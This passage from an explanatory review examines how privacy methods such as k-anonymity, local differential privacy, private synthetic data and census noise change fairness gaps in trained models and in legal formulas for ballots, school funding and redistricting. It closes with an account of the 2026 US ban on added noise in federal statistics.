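The experiments tested predictions on existing records and made no actual loan decisions. Most of the studies use Adult, a file of US census records from 1994, and count a prediction of high income as the favourable decision. Many also use COMPAS, a file on defendants in Broward County, Florida. Several treat the score that a risk-assessment tool gave each COMPAS defendant as the correct answer. In these studies, the equal-opportunity gap measures the difference between groups in how well the model reproduces the tool's low scores, not in how well it predicts who reoffended.

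### Coarsened tables

Arcolezi and colleagues trained models on Adult, COMPAS and a newer census file called ACSIncome. They made the records k-anonymous, with k up to 100, and also tested 2-diversity and t-closeness. The sensitive column was the outcome the models predicted, and every other column counted as a quasi-identifier. In this strict setting, the software could reach high values of k only when it was allowed to drop up to 20% of the records. The researchers coarsened the test records in the same way as the training records and averaged the results over 40 runs.

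On Adult, the gaps between men and women grew sharply.

| | Original records | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-opportunity gap | 0.2 | Almost 0.8 |
| Selection-rate gap | 0.38 | Almost 0.68 |

An equal-opportunity gap of 0.8 could mean that the model correctly identifies 90% of the high earners in one group and 10% in the other. The effect was smaller for race on Adult, where the gaps rose slightly at some values of k. On COMPAS and ACSIncome, at least two of the three group measures worsened for both gender and race.

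In their abstract, Arcolezi and colleagues report damage of up to "four orders of magnitude", which would be a ten-thousandfold increase. Their results don't support this. In the main text they describe the rise from 0.2 to nearly 0.8 as approximately fourfold, and they give no larger figure in the appendix's discussion. Since no gap can exceed 1, a ten-thousandfold rise would have to start from a gap of 0.0001 or less.

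Coarsening can widen the gap between groups. In a variation on the lender's file, the loan officers approve everyone whose income is above a threshold, which is 40% of group G and 70% of group H. A model trained on exact incomes would approve the same people, so the selection-rate gap would be 30 points and the equal-opportunity gap would be 0. If the lender merged all incomes into one band but kept the group column, the model could no longer distinguish between applicants in the same group. It could learn only that 40% of G and 70% of H were approved. With a cut-off of 50%, it would approve everyone in H and nobody in G, and both gaps would be 100 points.

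In the experiments, the software could also coarsen gender, in which case a proxy such as marital status might take its place. Arcolezi and colleagues give a more general explanation, that coarsening and suppression distort the relationship between group, other columns and outcome. It is therefore unclear how much of the rise comes from a model falling back on group averages.

The gaps between groups widened by similar amounts whether the tests used 10% of the data or all of it, so a shortage of records is not the main cause. Three other kinds of classifier gave similar results. Dropping more records, by raising the suppression limit from 10% to 50% at k = 10, narrowed some gaps slightly and widened others. Coarsening is therefore a more likely cause than the loss of unusual records.

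t-closeness offered little protection against the wider gaps, probably because the chosen values of t were so loose. About half the people in Adult earn more than the median, which was the default cut-off for high income. A matching group in which everyone does so is at a distance of 0.5 from the whole table. Setting t at 0.55 therefore rules out almost nothing, and t = 0.45 still allows a group in which 95% are high earners. 2-diversity is stricter when groups are small. With k = 2, every matching pair has to contain one high earner and one low earner, which leaves the model almost nothing to learn from. Accuracy was lowest at this setting and partly recovered as k rose.

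Arcolezi and colleagues also varied the income that counted as high and found the largest gaps when the cut-off was near the median. They recommend cut-offs below the 30th or above the 70th percentile. This advice is doubtful, because extreme cut-offs automatically limit the gap. If a model gives 90% of people the favourable decision and the two groups are equally large, the selection-rate gap can't exceed 20 points, even if everyone it rejects is in the same group.

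### Similar people, similar scores

Some measures of individual fairness improved while the group gaps widened. One of them, the average difference between each person's score and the scores of the 100 people with the most similar records, fell almost to zero once k reached 10.

Coarser inputs are enough to explain this. After coarsening, many of a person's nearest neighbours have exactly the same record, and a model has to give identical records identical scores. In the lender's example with a single income band, every member of G is refused. The individual measure would show perfect consistency even though the gap between groups is 100 points. It would also fail to detect that an applicant earning £60,000 is now treated the same as one earning £20,000, since their records no longer differ. A more convincing test would measure similarity using the original records.

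Arcolezi and colleagues warn against treating these scores as real improvements in fairness, and suggest checking individual cases. One measure of individual fairness, the largest change in score relative to the difference between two records, often became worse for k between 2 and 50. Another, the share of a person's neighbours who receive the same prediction, fell as k rose. The researchers interpret this fall as an improvement, but by their printed formula a lower value means less agreement, so either the formula or the interpretation must be wrong.

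### Randomised group labels

Three studies by overlapping teams used local differential privacy to randomise each person's race, sex or other attributes, trained models on the randomised data, and tested them on exact records. The gaps between groups mostly shrank or stayed about the same.

The original lender's file, with its two districts, shows why. Suppose every applicant randomises their group, while districts and past approvals remain exact. The table gives the approval rates a model would then learn. Using the applicant's true group, the model approves anyone whose group and district have a rate of at least 50%.

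| Group reported in the training data | Exact | ε = 1 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G, district 1 | 40% | 43% | 44% |
| H, district 1 | 70% | 52% | 49% |
| G, district 2 | 40% | 58% | 61% |
| H, district 2 | 70% | 67% | 66% |
| Selection-rate gap between G and H | 100 points | 80 points | 60 points |

At ε = 1, about 60% of the people in district 1 who report H really belong to G, because G is much larger there. Their lower approval rate pulls down the rate for the label H. In district 2 the opposite happens, and the approval rate for the label G rises. As the labels become less informative, treating them differently improves the model's predictions less.

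The gap stops shrinking at 60 points, the same gap the lender gets by deleting the group column. Heavy randomisation has nearly the same effect as deletion because district remains as a proxy for group.

Makhlouf and Arcolezi (2024), in *A Systematic and Formal Study of the Impact of Local Differential Privacy*, tested this with random forests, a common type of classifier, and averaged the results over 100 runs. Randomising race reduced the selection-rate gap from 0.21 to 0.15 on COMPAS and from 0.13 to 0.09 in a file of law graduates taking the bar exam. On Adult, randomising gender made little difference overall, but the gap among people with less education fell from 0.39 to 0.22 at ε = 0.1. Results for German credit applicants were unstable. Makhlouf and Arcolezi say this is because neither sex was at a disadvantage throughout the file; among applicants with a poor credit history, for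 instance, women had better outcomes.

Randomisation can also reverse a gap between groups and make it larger. In a dataset the researchers constructed to show this, a gap of 0.39 against one group became a gap of 0.46 against the other. This can happen when direct preference and a proxy work in opposite directions. For example, loan officers may favour group G within each district but approve fewer people in the district where most of G lives. If the preference outweighs the effect of the district, the gap starts out in G's favour. Randomising the group removes the preference but not the effect of the district, so the gap turns against G.

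In *(Local) Differential Privacy has NO Disparate Impact on Fairness*, Arcolezi, Makhlouf and Palamidessi (2023) compared seven methods of randomising four attributes at once, averaging over 20 runs. On the Adult dataset, the selection-rate gap between men and women fell from 0.37 to about 0.34, and the models lost only about 1% of their accuracy.

The gap fell only slightly, even though the model could learn next to nothing from the gender column. The researchers proposed dividing ε among the attributes in proportion to their number of possible values. Adult's four randomised attributes have 2, 5, 41 and 74 values, so gender gets only 2/122 of the total. With the simplest of the seven methods, an overall ε of 1 means that people report their true gender 50.4% of the time, which is hardly better than chance. Even an overall ε of 50, which gives almost no formal protection, raises this to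 only about 69%. Other columns, such as marital status or occupation, must therefore have carried most of the gap, which makes this comparison closer to a test of proxies than most of the other training comparisons.

However, the title's claim of "NO disparate impact" is too strong. In a dataset on public health insurance in Texas, the accuracy gap between people with and without disabilities widened from 0.17 to 0.3.

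A simpler version of the lender's file, without districts, shows that randomisation can close the gap in selection rates while widening the gap in accuracy. With exact groups, the model approves all of H and none of G, and its decisions match the loan officers' for 70% of H and 60% of G. When the groups are randomised at ε = 0.5, the officers' approval rate is above 50% under both labels, so the model approves everybody. The selection-rate gap falls from 100 points to 0, but the accuracy gap rises from 10 points to 30, because the model's decisions now match the officers' for 70% of H and only 40% of G.

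*On the Impact of Multi-dimensional Local Differential Privacy on Fairness* (Makhlouf, Arcolezi and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar pattern. Randomising race alone reduced the selection-rate gap on COMPAS from 0.23 to 0.15, and randomising race, gender and age together reduced it to 0, because this also randomised some of the proxies. But the accuracy gap grew. Accuracy fell more for the disadvantaged group when the favourable outcome was common, as it does for G in the lender's file, and more for the advantaged group when it was rare. In some cases, randomisation made a model unfair by a measure on which it had been nearly fair.

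Makhlouf and colleagues recommend randomising as many sensitive attributes as possible, because the gaps then close at a higher ε. But at the same ε, randomising more attributes also removes more information. In their artificial dataset, the model had three inputs with twelve possible combinations of values. At ε = 2, randomising the group alone preserves the true group for 88% of people, while randomising all three inputs together preserves the true combination for only 40%. The gaps close at a higher ε partly because the model has less information to distinguish between people.

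Coarsening and randomisation had opposite effects on the Adult dataset, although the two studies used the same version of it, similar income cut-offs and similar classifiers.

| | Coarsened tables | Randomised attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Columns altered | All except income | Gender, race, native country and age |
| Test records | Coarsened | Exact |
| Selection-rate gap between men and women | 0.38 to almost 0.68 | 0.37 to about 0.34 |

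Randomising the group labels gives a model less basis for treating groups differently and keeps most information about individuals, while coarsening every column removes much of that information. The results for coarsened tables come from tests on coarsened records, so they apply to an organisation that also makes its decisions from such records, whereas a bank usually knows an applicant's exact income.

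In 2019, Eugene Bagdasaryan, Omid Poursaeed and Vitaly Shmatikov found that adding noise during training reduced accuracy more for disadvantaged groups than for others. The noise has to hide each person's influence on the whole model, and a small group has little influence to begin with. By contrast, randomising a group column leaves the link between the other columns and the outcome unchanged. Anderson Santana de Oliveira and colleagues later found that the harm from training noise became negligible when they chose new training settings for the private model instead of reusing those of the ordinary one.

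### Small groups in synthetic data

Differentially private generators add noise either to the statistics they learn from or during training, and the method determines whether small groups grow or shrink in the synthetic data. *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects* (Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro, 2021) compared three generators. PrivBayes, which builds records from noisy tables of counts, made the groups more equal in size (a Robin Hood effect). PATE-GAN, which uses neural networks, enlarged the majority and shrank the minority (a Matthew effect). DP-WGAN, another neural generator, showed some of each effect.

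Stronger privacy and greater imbalance between groups made these distortions larger. At an imbalance of 0.1, PATE-GAN failed to learn one of the classes at all, even with weak privacy. A user who trained a model on its output would have no examples of that class. The Robin Hood effect doesn't necessarily help a small group, because a generator can produce more records of its members without describing them accurately.

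### Model simplicity, sample size and noise

Noise is only one reason why synthetic records may describe one group worse than another. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes noise from two other causes. It measures how much quality each group loses when synthetic data replace the real data, which separates damage done by the generator from bias that was already there. By this standard, a perfect copy of a biased file is fair because it does no further harm to any group.

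A generator that is too simple can misrepresent a smaller group. Suppose approval depends on salary in group H and on years of employment in group G. If H is much larger, a generator that links approval to only one column will probably use salary. Approval in the synthetic records for G will then depend on salary instead of years of employment, no matter how many records the generator was trained on and even if it adds no noise.

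Another cause is sample size. If half of a group has some characteristic, the share measured in a random sample of 400 is typically off by 2.5 percentage points, and in a sample of 40 by about 8. Privacy noise adds error that grows faster as the group shrinks, and its effect on a share is ten times as large for 40 people as for 400. Generators also have to divide ε among the many counts they publish, which makes each one noisier.

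Andrey and colleagues tested these causes on artificial populations described by six yes-or-no attributes, drawing 40,000 records from each. They started with two groups of equal size, then reduced one group to 10% of the population, made its pattern more complicated, or did both. The synthetic data was consistently less accurate for the smaller group, even when the generator added no privacy noise. MST, a generator that allows only a simple tree of links between columns, nearly always did worse for the group with the more complicated pattern. Generators that were too simple for that pattern did worse still when the group was also small.

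Noise could add to the harm by leading a generator to choose the wrong links. AIM repeatedly selects tables of counts to measure and adds noise to them. Without the noise, it performed about equally well for groups of the same size, but at ε = 1 it did worse for the group with the more complicated pattern. Noise had no visible effect on MST, because most of its errors already came from its simplicity.

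The researchers then generated synthetic versions of nearly 490,000 census records of Black and White residents of five US states. White people outnumbered Black people by about ten to one. The next table shows each group's average error in two-column tables, such as education by income, measured by the distance that t-closeness uses for plain categories.

| Generator | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
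|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, ε = 1 | 2.9 points | 3.0 | 8.6 | 8.8 |
| AIM, no privacy noise | 3.2 | 3.5 | 12.0 | 11.2 |
| MST, ε = 1 | 7.9 | 7.2 | 16.3 | 16.6 |
| MST, no privacy noise | 7.6 | 6.9 | 16.0 | 16.4 |

The errors for Black people were at least twice as large in every row, with or without noise. Andrey and colleagues had to build their own noise-free versions of both generators, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noise. It still shows that a publisher can't expect to equalise the errors just by weakening the privacy guarantee.

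One possible remedy is to fit a separate generator to each group. Since each person belongs to only one group, this doesn't require a larger ε. Each generator can learn the patterns in its own group, but it has fewer records to learn from. The researchers trained classifiers to predict income from the synthetic records and compared them with classifiers trained on the real records. The figures below are losses in AUC, in hundredths.

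| Generator | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, ε = 1, one for everyone | 1.20 | 1.56 | 2.04 | 1.91 |
| AIM, ε = 1, separate | 1.36 | 1.56 | 2.55 | 2.71 |
| AIM, ε = 10, one for everyone | 0.77 | 1.05 | 1.37 | 1.27 |
| AIM, ε = 10, separate | 0.62 | 0.77 | 1.21 | 0.75 |
| MST, ε = 10, one for everyone | 7.89 | 10.37 | 8.05 | 9.97 |
| MST, ε = 10, separate | 7.30 | 12.65 | 15.91 | 11.58 |

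Fitting a separate AIM generator to each group improved predictions for every group at ε = 10. At ε = 1, it made predictions worse for Black men and women, because the noise distorted their smaller files more. With MST, separate generators nearly doubled the loss for Black men, even though they roughly halved the error in that group's two-column tables.

Accurate tables and useful predictions are therefore different goals. When one MST generator produced the data for all groups, its tables were much less accurate for Black people, but the classifiers lost the most accuracy for women of both races. A publisher who checks only whether the synthetic tables resemble the real ones could miss the classifiers' losses for women. With AIM, AUC fell by at most about 0.03 for any group, so a large relative difference between groups need not mean many wrong decisions.

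### Correcting bias after synthesis

A user who receives synthetic data can try to correct bias by changing the records before training, the training itself, or the finished model's decisions. In *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) compared eight methods across these three stages, using Adult, COMPAS, census records from Utah and an artificial dataset with built-in bias. They trained three kinds of classifier on data from AIM, varied ε from 0.05 to 20, and ran each experiment with 20 random seeds.

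The next table compares corrected models with uncorrected ones trained on the same synthetic data, across nearly 21,000 pairs.

| Measure | Average change in the gap | Share of comparisons in which it narrowed |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-opportunity gap | −0.119 | 72.6% |
| Selection-rate gap | −0.088 | 74.4% |
| Accuracy gap | +0.020 | 40.0% |

Correction usually helped qualified members of both groups get more equal treatment, but it did not generally make the model equally accurate for them.

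Among the methods that change the records, reweighing was the most dependable. It gives some records more weight than others, so that group and outcome are unrelated in the weighted data. In the lender's file, each approved member of G would count as 1.375 people and each approved member of H as about 0.79, which would bring both approval rates to 55%. Reweighing narrowed gaps in selection rate more than gaps in equal opportunity, and it made predictions somewhat less accurate. A more drastic method, which rewrites the records to hide group membership, brought both gaps close to zero but made predictions much worse. On COMPAS, it sometimes left only one outcome for the model to learn.

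Adding a fairness requirement to the training was a gentler approach. Of the two methods that did this, one preserved accuracy and narrowed the gaps moderately, while the other had little effect. Trying 25 combinations of settings for each method did not change these results.

Two methods that adjust finished decisions did best overall. Reject-option classification changes only uncertain cases. With a cut-off of 50%, it might approve members of the disadvantaged group who score between 45% and 55% and refuse members of the other group in that range. Equalised-odds adjustment changes some decisions at random, at a different rate for each group, until the groups' error rates match. A third method, also designed to keep the scores interpretable as probabilities, was less reliable.

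These adjustments work well because synthetic data can distort a model's scores without destroying its ability to rank people. Suppose a model trained on synthetic records scores every member of group G 15 points too low. It still ranks the members of G correctly, so lowering their cut-off by 15 points fully corrects the decisions, and the user has to estimate only that one number. Reweighing and retraining, by contrast, derive their corrections from the same distorted records that caused the problem. Angelozzi and Arcolezi similarly explain that changing decisions uses whatever predictive information survives the synthesis.

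The measured advantage was modest. The researchers scored each model by its distance from perfect accuracy and no gap:

score = √(½(1 − accuracy)² + ½ gap²).

They also repeated the calculation with F1, another measure of predictive quality, in place of accuracy. Adjusting decisions improved the resulting score, where lower is better, by an average of 0.020 over the best method that changes the records and 0.029 over the best that changes the training. For a model that is 80% accurate, closing a ten-point gap would improve the score by about 0.017. The comparison included only the two successful methods of adjusting decisions, not the third. It also left out the accuracy gap, which correction had not improved overall.

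Those methods had a further advantage in the main experiments because Angelozzi and Arcolezi set the adjustments using real records, which someone who downloads only a synthetic file would not have. They used 60% of the real records to produce the synthetic data, 20% to set the adjustments and 20% for testing. The differential privacy guarantee covered the people in the first 60%, but not the people whose unprotected records were used to set the adjustments.

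Angelozzi and Arcolezi therefore repeated the experiments, this time also using synthetic records to set the adjustments. The same two methods still performed best, although the noise affected them more when ε was below 1. The quality of the generator also limited their results. With data from MST, corrections reduced the gaps, but accuracy remained well below that of corrected models trained on real records, even at high values of ε. A lender that doesn't collect the attribute still can't apply separate cut-offs for each group.

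## Public funding and voting rules recalculated with protected census data

Officials make many public decisions by applying a formula set by law to published statistics, without a trained model. These formulas determine, for example, whether a school district gets a grant or a county has to print ballots in Spanish. Researchers measure the effect of privacy protection by applying the same formula to the original and protected counts. Most of these studies use US census data.

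### Ballots in minority languages

Section 203 of the US Voting Rights Act requires some counties and towns to provide election materials in a minority language. According to *Fair Decision Making Using Privacy-Protected Data* (Pujol, McKenna and colleagues, 2019), the requirement applies when more than 5% of voting-age citizens, or more than 10,000 of them, speak the language and have limited English, and more than 1.31% of those people have less than a fifth-grade education.

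Suppose two counties pass the first part, and in each, 2% of the people with limited English have that little schooling, so both qualify. The table shows what happens if the Census Bureau adds Laplace noise at ε = 1.

| | Small county | Large county |
|---|---|---|
| People with limited English | 200 | 20,000 |
| Those with less than a fifth-grade education | 4 | 400 |
| Threshold (1.31%) | 2.62 | 262 |
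| Margin above the threshold | 1.38 | 138 |
| Chance that noise removes the ballots | 13% | Practically 0 |

Noise puts a count that is d people away from a threshold on the wrong side with probability ½e^(−εd). The noise averages zero in both counties, but it can only hurt a county that qualifies, because a higher count brings no additional benefit, and it can only help a county just below the threshold. Voters in the small county would lose their ballots in about one in eight releases, even though the schooling rate is the same in both counties.

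Pujol and colleagues ran the real rule 1,000 times at each privacy setting on data from 5,180 jurisdictions, 175 of which qualified for Spanish. They compared plain Laplace noise with DAWA, a more elaborate method that groups areas with similar counts and smooths the differences between them.

| ε | Laplace: places recognised over 95% of the time | Laplace: lowest recognition rate | DAWA: places recognised over 95% of the time | DAWA: lowest recognition rate |
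|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | Over 95% | 99% | Under 25% |
| 1 | 92% | 55% | 87% | Under 25% |
| 0.1 | 74% | 37% | 61% | 0 |
| 0.01 | 33% | 37% | 22% | 0 |

With Laplace noise at ε = 0.1, Maricopa County, Arizona, which has over four million residents, qualified every time, while Knox County, Texas, which has fewer than 4,000, qualified 63% of the time.

DAWA did worse than Laplace even though its counts were as accurate at ε = 0.1 and 30% more accurate at ε = 0.01. It sometimes grouped a qualifying place with others that didn't qualify, and that place then lost its translated ballots in every run. An agency that chooses a method by average error alone could therefore deprive more voters of ballots they can read.

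To correct this, Pujol and colleagues used the noisy counts to estimate the probability that each place truly qualified, and awarded ballots whenever that probability passed a chosen level. At ε = 1, this could raise the lowest recognition rate for qualifying places from 54% to 80%. But the number of places that would have to print ballots unnecessarily rose from 334 to 870, while only 175 places qualify. The extra printing cost is arguably a smaller harm than leaving citizens unable to read a ballot. The method also requires the publisher to disclose how it generated the noise.

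### Shares of a school budget

Title I, the main US programme for schools with poor children, divides much of its money in proportion to need. A district's share is

(state spending per pupil × eligible children in the district) / (the same product summed over all districts).

Noise biases these shares upward for small districts and downward for large ones. Rounding negative counts up to zero raises the average published count of a district with x eligible children by e^(−εx)/(2ε). A district with eight eligible children would appear to have 10.2 on average at ε = 0.1, and 504 at ε = 0.001. The counts for large districts stay right on average, but the overcounts in small districts inflate the total, so the large districts' shares fall.

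Dividing each district's count by the total has a weaker effect in the opposite direction. Suppose two districts have 100 and 300 eligible children, and noise is equally likely to raise or lower each count by 50. The smaller district's true share is 25%, but its average share over the four possible outcomes is 24.2%. Overcounting raises the district's share less than undercounting lowers it, because a higher count also raises the total.

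Tran, Fioretto and colleagues explain the general pattern in *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* (2021). For a smooth formula f and noise that averages zero,

average bias ≈ ½ × variance of the noise × f″,

where f″ measures how sharply the formula curves, added up over all the counts it uses. A rule that pays a fixed sum per child has no curvature, so each district gets the right amount on average. Title I divides a fixed budget, which introduces curvature. In their simulation of New York, some districts received up to $42,000 less than they should have. They also simulated the ballot rule and found that errors depended strongly on how far a place was from the thresholds.

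Earlier work, such as *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (2018), weighed the privacy of poor households against the misallocation of Title I money. According to Pujol and colleagues, this work measured inaccuracy by total squared error, which doesn't show who loses. So they compared the average grant with the correct one in each district, using counts of children eligible for free lunches because exact Title I counts were unavailable. The results below are for 888 Michigan districts with Laplace noise.

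| ε | Average grant to the smallest districts | Average grant to the largest districts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.01 times the correct amount | 0.001% too low |
| 0.1 | 10 times | 0.05% too low |
| 0.001 | 500 times | 50% too low |

The multiples for the smallest districts look too high. Pujol and colleagues report that no Michigan district has fewer than eight eligible children. For a district with eight, the formula for zeroed counts allows an increase of at most about 63 times at ε = 0.001 and 1.3 times at ε = 0.1. The reported direction of the bias is still correct, and privacy protection in effect shifts funding from large districts to small ones. The distortion was milder in Florida, which has fewer and larger districts.

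With DAWA at ε = 0.001, 381 of the Michigan districts were involved in at least one reversal, in which a district with more eligible children could expect less money than one with fewer. Pujol and colleagues designed a formula that gives every district at least its correct grant with 95% probability. The formula would need a budget 8.2% larger at ε = 0.1 and 5.7 times as large at ε = 0.001.

An ε of 0.001 is extreme, since it makes each district's count of children wrong by 1,000 on average. But an agency has to divide its overall ε among all its tables, so the ε for a single table may be very small.

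Noise can also make a rule fairer on average. Pujol and colleagues simulated the division of 543 seats in India's lower house among 35 states and territories. A state entitled to 2.4 seats always gets two without noise but sometimes gets three with it, so its average moves closer to 2.4. But a state receives only one result, and in single results the gap between the best- and worst-treated states grew as the noise increased.

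All these simulations treat the original counts as exact. In 2022, Ryan Steed and colleagues dropped that assumption for Title I, which distributed over $11.6 billion in 2021 according to *Impacts of Differential Privacy* (2023). The programme relies on poverty estimates from surveys and statistical models, so they contain errors before anyone adds noise. Steed and colleagues simulated those errors and found that they cost the losing districts about $1.06 billion in total. Adding privacy noise at ε = 0.1 increased the loss by about $50 million, or 5%. The existing errors particularly disadvantaged marginalised groups. Averaging over several years reduced the harm from both the existing errors and the privacy noise.

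How the privacy noise compares with the uncertainty in a poverty estimate depends on ε. At ε = 0.1, the noise changes a district's count by ten children on average, which is small compared with that uncertainty, but a hundred times as much noise would not be small. For moderate noise, Steed and colleagues make a good case that changing the funding formula would help poor districts more than removing the privacy protection.

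### Redistricting

After each census, US states redraw their electoral districts so that the districts in each state have nearly equal populations. Mapmakers also need counts by race, because the Voting Rights Act forbids plans that dilute minority votes. For the 2020 census, the Census Bureau left each state's total population exact but added noise to the counts for smaller areas.

The Bureau added noise to counts for areas of every size, from the nation down to the block, then adjusted them so that every count was a non-negative whole number and the block counts added up to those of the larger areas. The adjustment can create bias that the noise alone doesn't. Suppose a neighbourhood has 20 blocks, and its ten Black residents all live on one of them. With noise at ε = 0.5 and negative counts set to zero, each of the 19 other blocks gains one Black resident on average. If the publisher then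 scales the counts down so that they total ten again, only three or four of the ten remain on the right block. The Bureau's adjustment was more sophisticated, but it faced the same problem.

Kenny and colleagues found that the census privacy system undercounted precincts with a mix of races or parties and overcounted more uniform ones. They also simulated district plans and concluded that the noise would probably prevent states from meeting the "one person, one vote" standard as courts interpret it, because districts with equal populations in the published data could have unequal populations in reality.

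Aloni Cohen, Moon Duchin and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion from reconstructed data for Texas. They found that mapmakers could still draw districts with tolerably equal populations despite the noise. Errors in small areas partly cancel out across a district, especially when mapmakers build it from larger pieces. They also found that lawyers could still detect racially polarised voting, where racial groups prefer different candidates, which they often need to prove in voting-rights cases.

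The baseline in Kenny and colleagues' comparison is also a problem. The published 2010 counts already contained errors from swapping, so the new system may not have caused all of the differences by race. But swapping had left each block's total population unchanged, so this objection doesn't apply to their finding about equal populations. A better objection to that finding is that census counts were never exact. The Bureau's own follow-up survey estimated that the 2020 census undercounted Black people by 3.3%, Hispanic people by 5%, and American Indians and Alaska Natives on reservations by 5.6%. Courts treat the published numbers as exact because they need a fixed figure to apply.

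The Bureau responded to criticism of its test versions by raising ε to 19.61 and changing the adjustment to make racial counts in small areas more accurate. It later released the noisy counts from before the adjustment, so Kenny and colleagues could study the two stages separately in 2024. The unadjusted counts were too noisy to use directly, particularly for Hispanic and multiracial people. The adjustment removed much of that noise and made the data about as accurate as swapping had made it. Errors from both systems were generally no larger than other census errors but could be large in places with few people.

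The adjustment adds some bias but makes errors much smaller. A researcher who adds up hundreds of blocks may prefer the unadjusted counts, because their errors tend to cancel out. A town council that needs one usable number for one neighbourhood is better off with the adjusted count.

### The 2026 ban on noise

On 4 June 2026, the US Commerce Department banned added noise in all new statistical products of the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The department's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) makes coarsening, which includes rounding, merging categories and giving ranges, the preferred method. It permits suppression only as a last resort, where the law prohibits coarsening or where coarsening would substantially defeat a product's accuracy or usability.

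The ban covers record swapping and synthetic data as well as differential privacy, because the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) counts them all as noise. The Bureau protected the 1990, 2000 and 2010 censuses with swapping and the 2020 census with differential privacy, so the ban rules out the main method used in each of the last four censuses. The ban does not affect data already published. Researchers may still use noise in papers that carry a disclaimer saying the views are their own.

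The order gives little reasoning. It makes accurate and objective information the primary goal and declares noise inconsistent with the department's policies. The Bureau adds that noise had raised concerns about accuracy and trust. Jarosz, Lee and Dick (2026) report in *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* that Bureau leaders, speaking at a statistics conference in Boston on 2 August, called noise difficult to explain to data users but offered anecdotes instead of strong research. Hart (2026) reports in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* that the leaders also argued that users can see coarsening and suppression and allow for them.

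That argument works well against swapping, because the Bureau kept the details secret, but less well against differential privacy, where an agency can publish exactly how it generated the noise. Pujol and colleagues needed that information for both their repairs.

The ban doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Suppose 100 villages each have four Native American residents. If the Bureau rounds each village's count to the nearest ten, it publishes 100 zeros, which add up to zero. With Laplace noise at ε = 1, each village's count is off by one person on average, but the sum is typically within about 14 of the true 400. Publishing a rounded regional total would fix the sum, but the villages would still show zero. This is only a rough comparison because the two methods don't offer the same protection. It supports the argument in the Association of Public Data Users' *Explaining Department Administrative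 Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026) that modern methods are often more accurate than rounding.

Rounding up or down at random, so that four becomes ten 40% of the time and zero otherwise, would keep the sum right on average. Hart reports that the Bureau still allows random rounding for some products, subject to approval, but not for the 2030 census.

Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, a post that other leading researchers co-signed, argues that the order will produce less useful statistics, weaker protection, or both. One example shows how coarsening can fail. A county has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. The North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler are publicly owned. To hide individual firms, the Bureau publishes only totals that each cover two of them. With invented staff numbers, they might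 look like this:

| Published total | Employees |
|---|---|
| Both firms in North Bend | 20 |
| Both firms in South Bend | 25 |
| Both breweries | 32 |
| Both bottlers | 13 |
| Both publicly owned firms | 17 |

Adding the North Bend and publicly owned totals counts the North Bend brewery twice and each bottler once. Subtracting the bottlers' total leaves 20 + 17 − 13 = 24, so the brewery has 12 employees. Subtraction then gives the other three firms' numbers. The Bureau could prevent this by withholding one of the totals, but it would have to check for such combinations across every table it publishes.

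Desfontaines explains in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that the Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for 2020 because, among the options that stopped outsiders from reconstructing individual records, it kept the statistics most useful. The Bureau must still legally keep those records confidential, so taking away the best tool can only worsen the trade-off between privacy and usefulness. Desfontaines predicts that future releases will be either useless compared with past ones or very unsafe.

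This prediction is too broad. The Bureau already protects most of its economic indicators by suppression, and national figures rarely expose anyone. BEA had researched noise and was ready to adopt it for its foreign investment statistics, but used rounding and aggregation instead, which it reports still let it publish more data. The critics have the stronger case about detailed tables of small places, where coarsening removes most of the detail or leaves enough overlapping totals to expose people.

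Dwork and the co-signatories also consider the order political. They point out that the Center for Renewing America, a group founded by White House budget director Russell Vought, had complained that differential privacy would prevent anyone from learning individuals' citizenship status from the census. Census officials denied any political objective, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026).

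### Tables the Bureau may stop publishing

Accounts of the August conference differ on how much data will disappear. Hart reports that officials said no statistical product would be discontinued. Talking Points Memo, relying on audience members' notes, reports that officials confirmed the Bureau would withdraw entire datasets. Both accounts could be true if a survey continues without some of its tables, though Hart's is first-hand. Either way, officials acknowledged that less data would be available. Michael Hawes, a Census Bureau statistician who chaired the session, said, "There will be consequences. That's unavoidable." Later that month, the Bureau confirmed that its remaining methods can reduce detail, especially for small areas and population groups.

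The last redistricting file without noise dates from 1980. Officials told the conference that it had less detail on race, no figures for the voting-age population, and block counts only in some areas. Jarosz and colleagues expect less detail again in 2030. Mapmakers could then balance the total populations of districts but would have poorer evidence on whether a plan dilutes minority votes.

The order may also affect what the Bureau collects. Jarosz and colleagues describe leaked plans for the 2030 census that cite the order as a reason to drop questions on race and ethnicity. The plans are not final, but if the Bureau adopted them, even researchers with access to its confidential records could no longer get racial counts from the census.

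The Bureau can keep publishing detailed employment data for now. The Economic Innovation Group's *A New Threat to Economic Data* explains that noise lets the Bureau publish local figures on hiring and earnings by age, sex, race and education. About a dozen states supply the underlying records under agreements that require noise, so the Bureau will keep using it until the states revise those agreements.

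The order first affected the American Community Survey, the main source of local data between censuses. In a notice of 4 August 2026, the Census Bureau left the release date for the survey's 2025 one-year estimates open while it assessed the order. An October notice set the date for 29 October, and on 4 December the Bureau was still working towards releasing the five-year estimates in January 2027 (Census Bureau, 2026). The new methods will apply to only one of the five years in that file. The first five-year file that fully complies with the order will cover the years up to 2029. The Bureau plans to show the public a trial version of its 2030 census methods in mid-2027.

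The American Community Survey's one-year estimates cover only places with at least 65,000 people, though a less detailed version covers those above 20,000. Few Native American reservations are that large, so most tribal areas depend on the five-year estimates. The Association of Public Data Users (APDU) warns that tribal and rural areas stand to lose the most detail under the order, and notes that 33 counties in Kansas have fewer than 4,000 residents.

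### Suppressed counts of Native Americans

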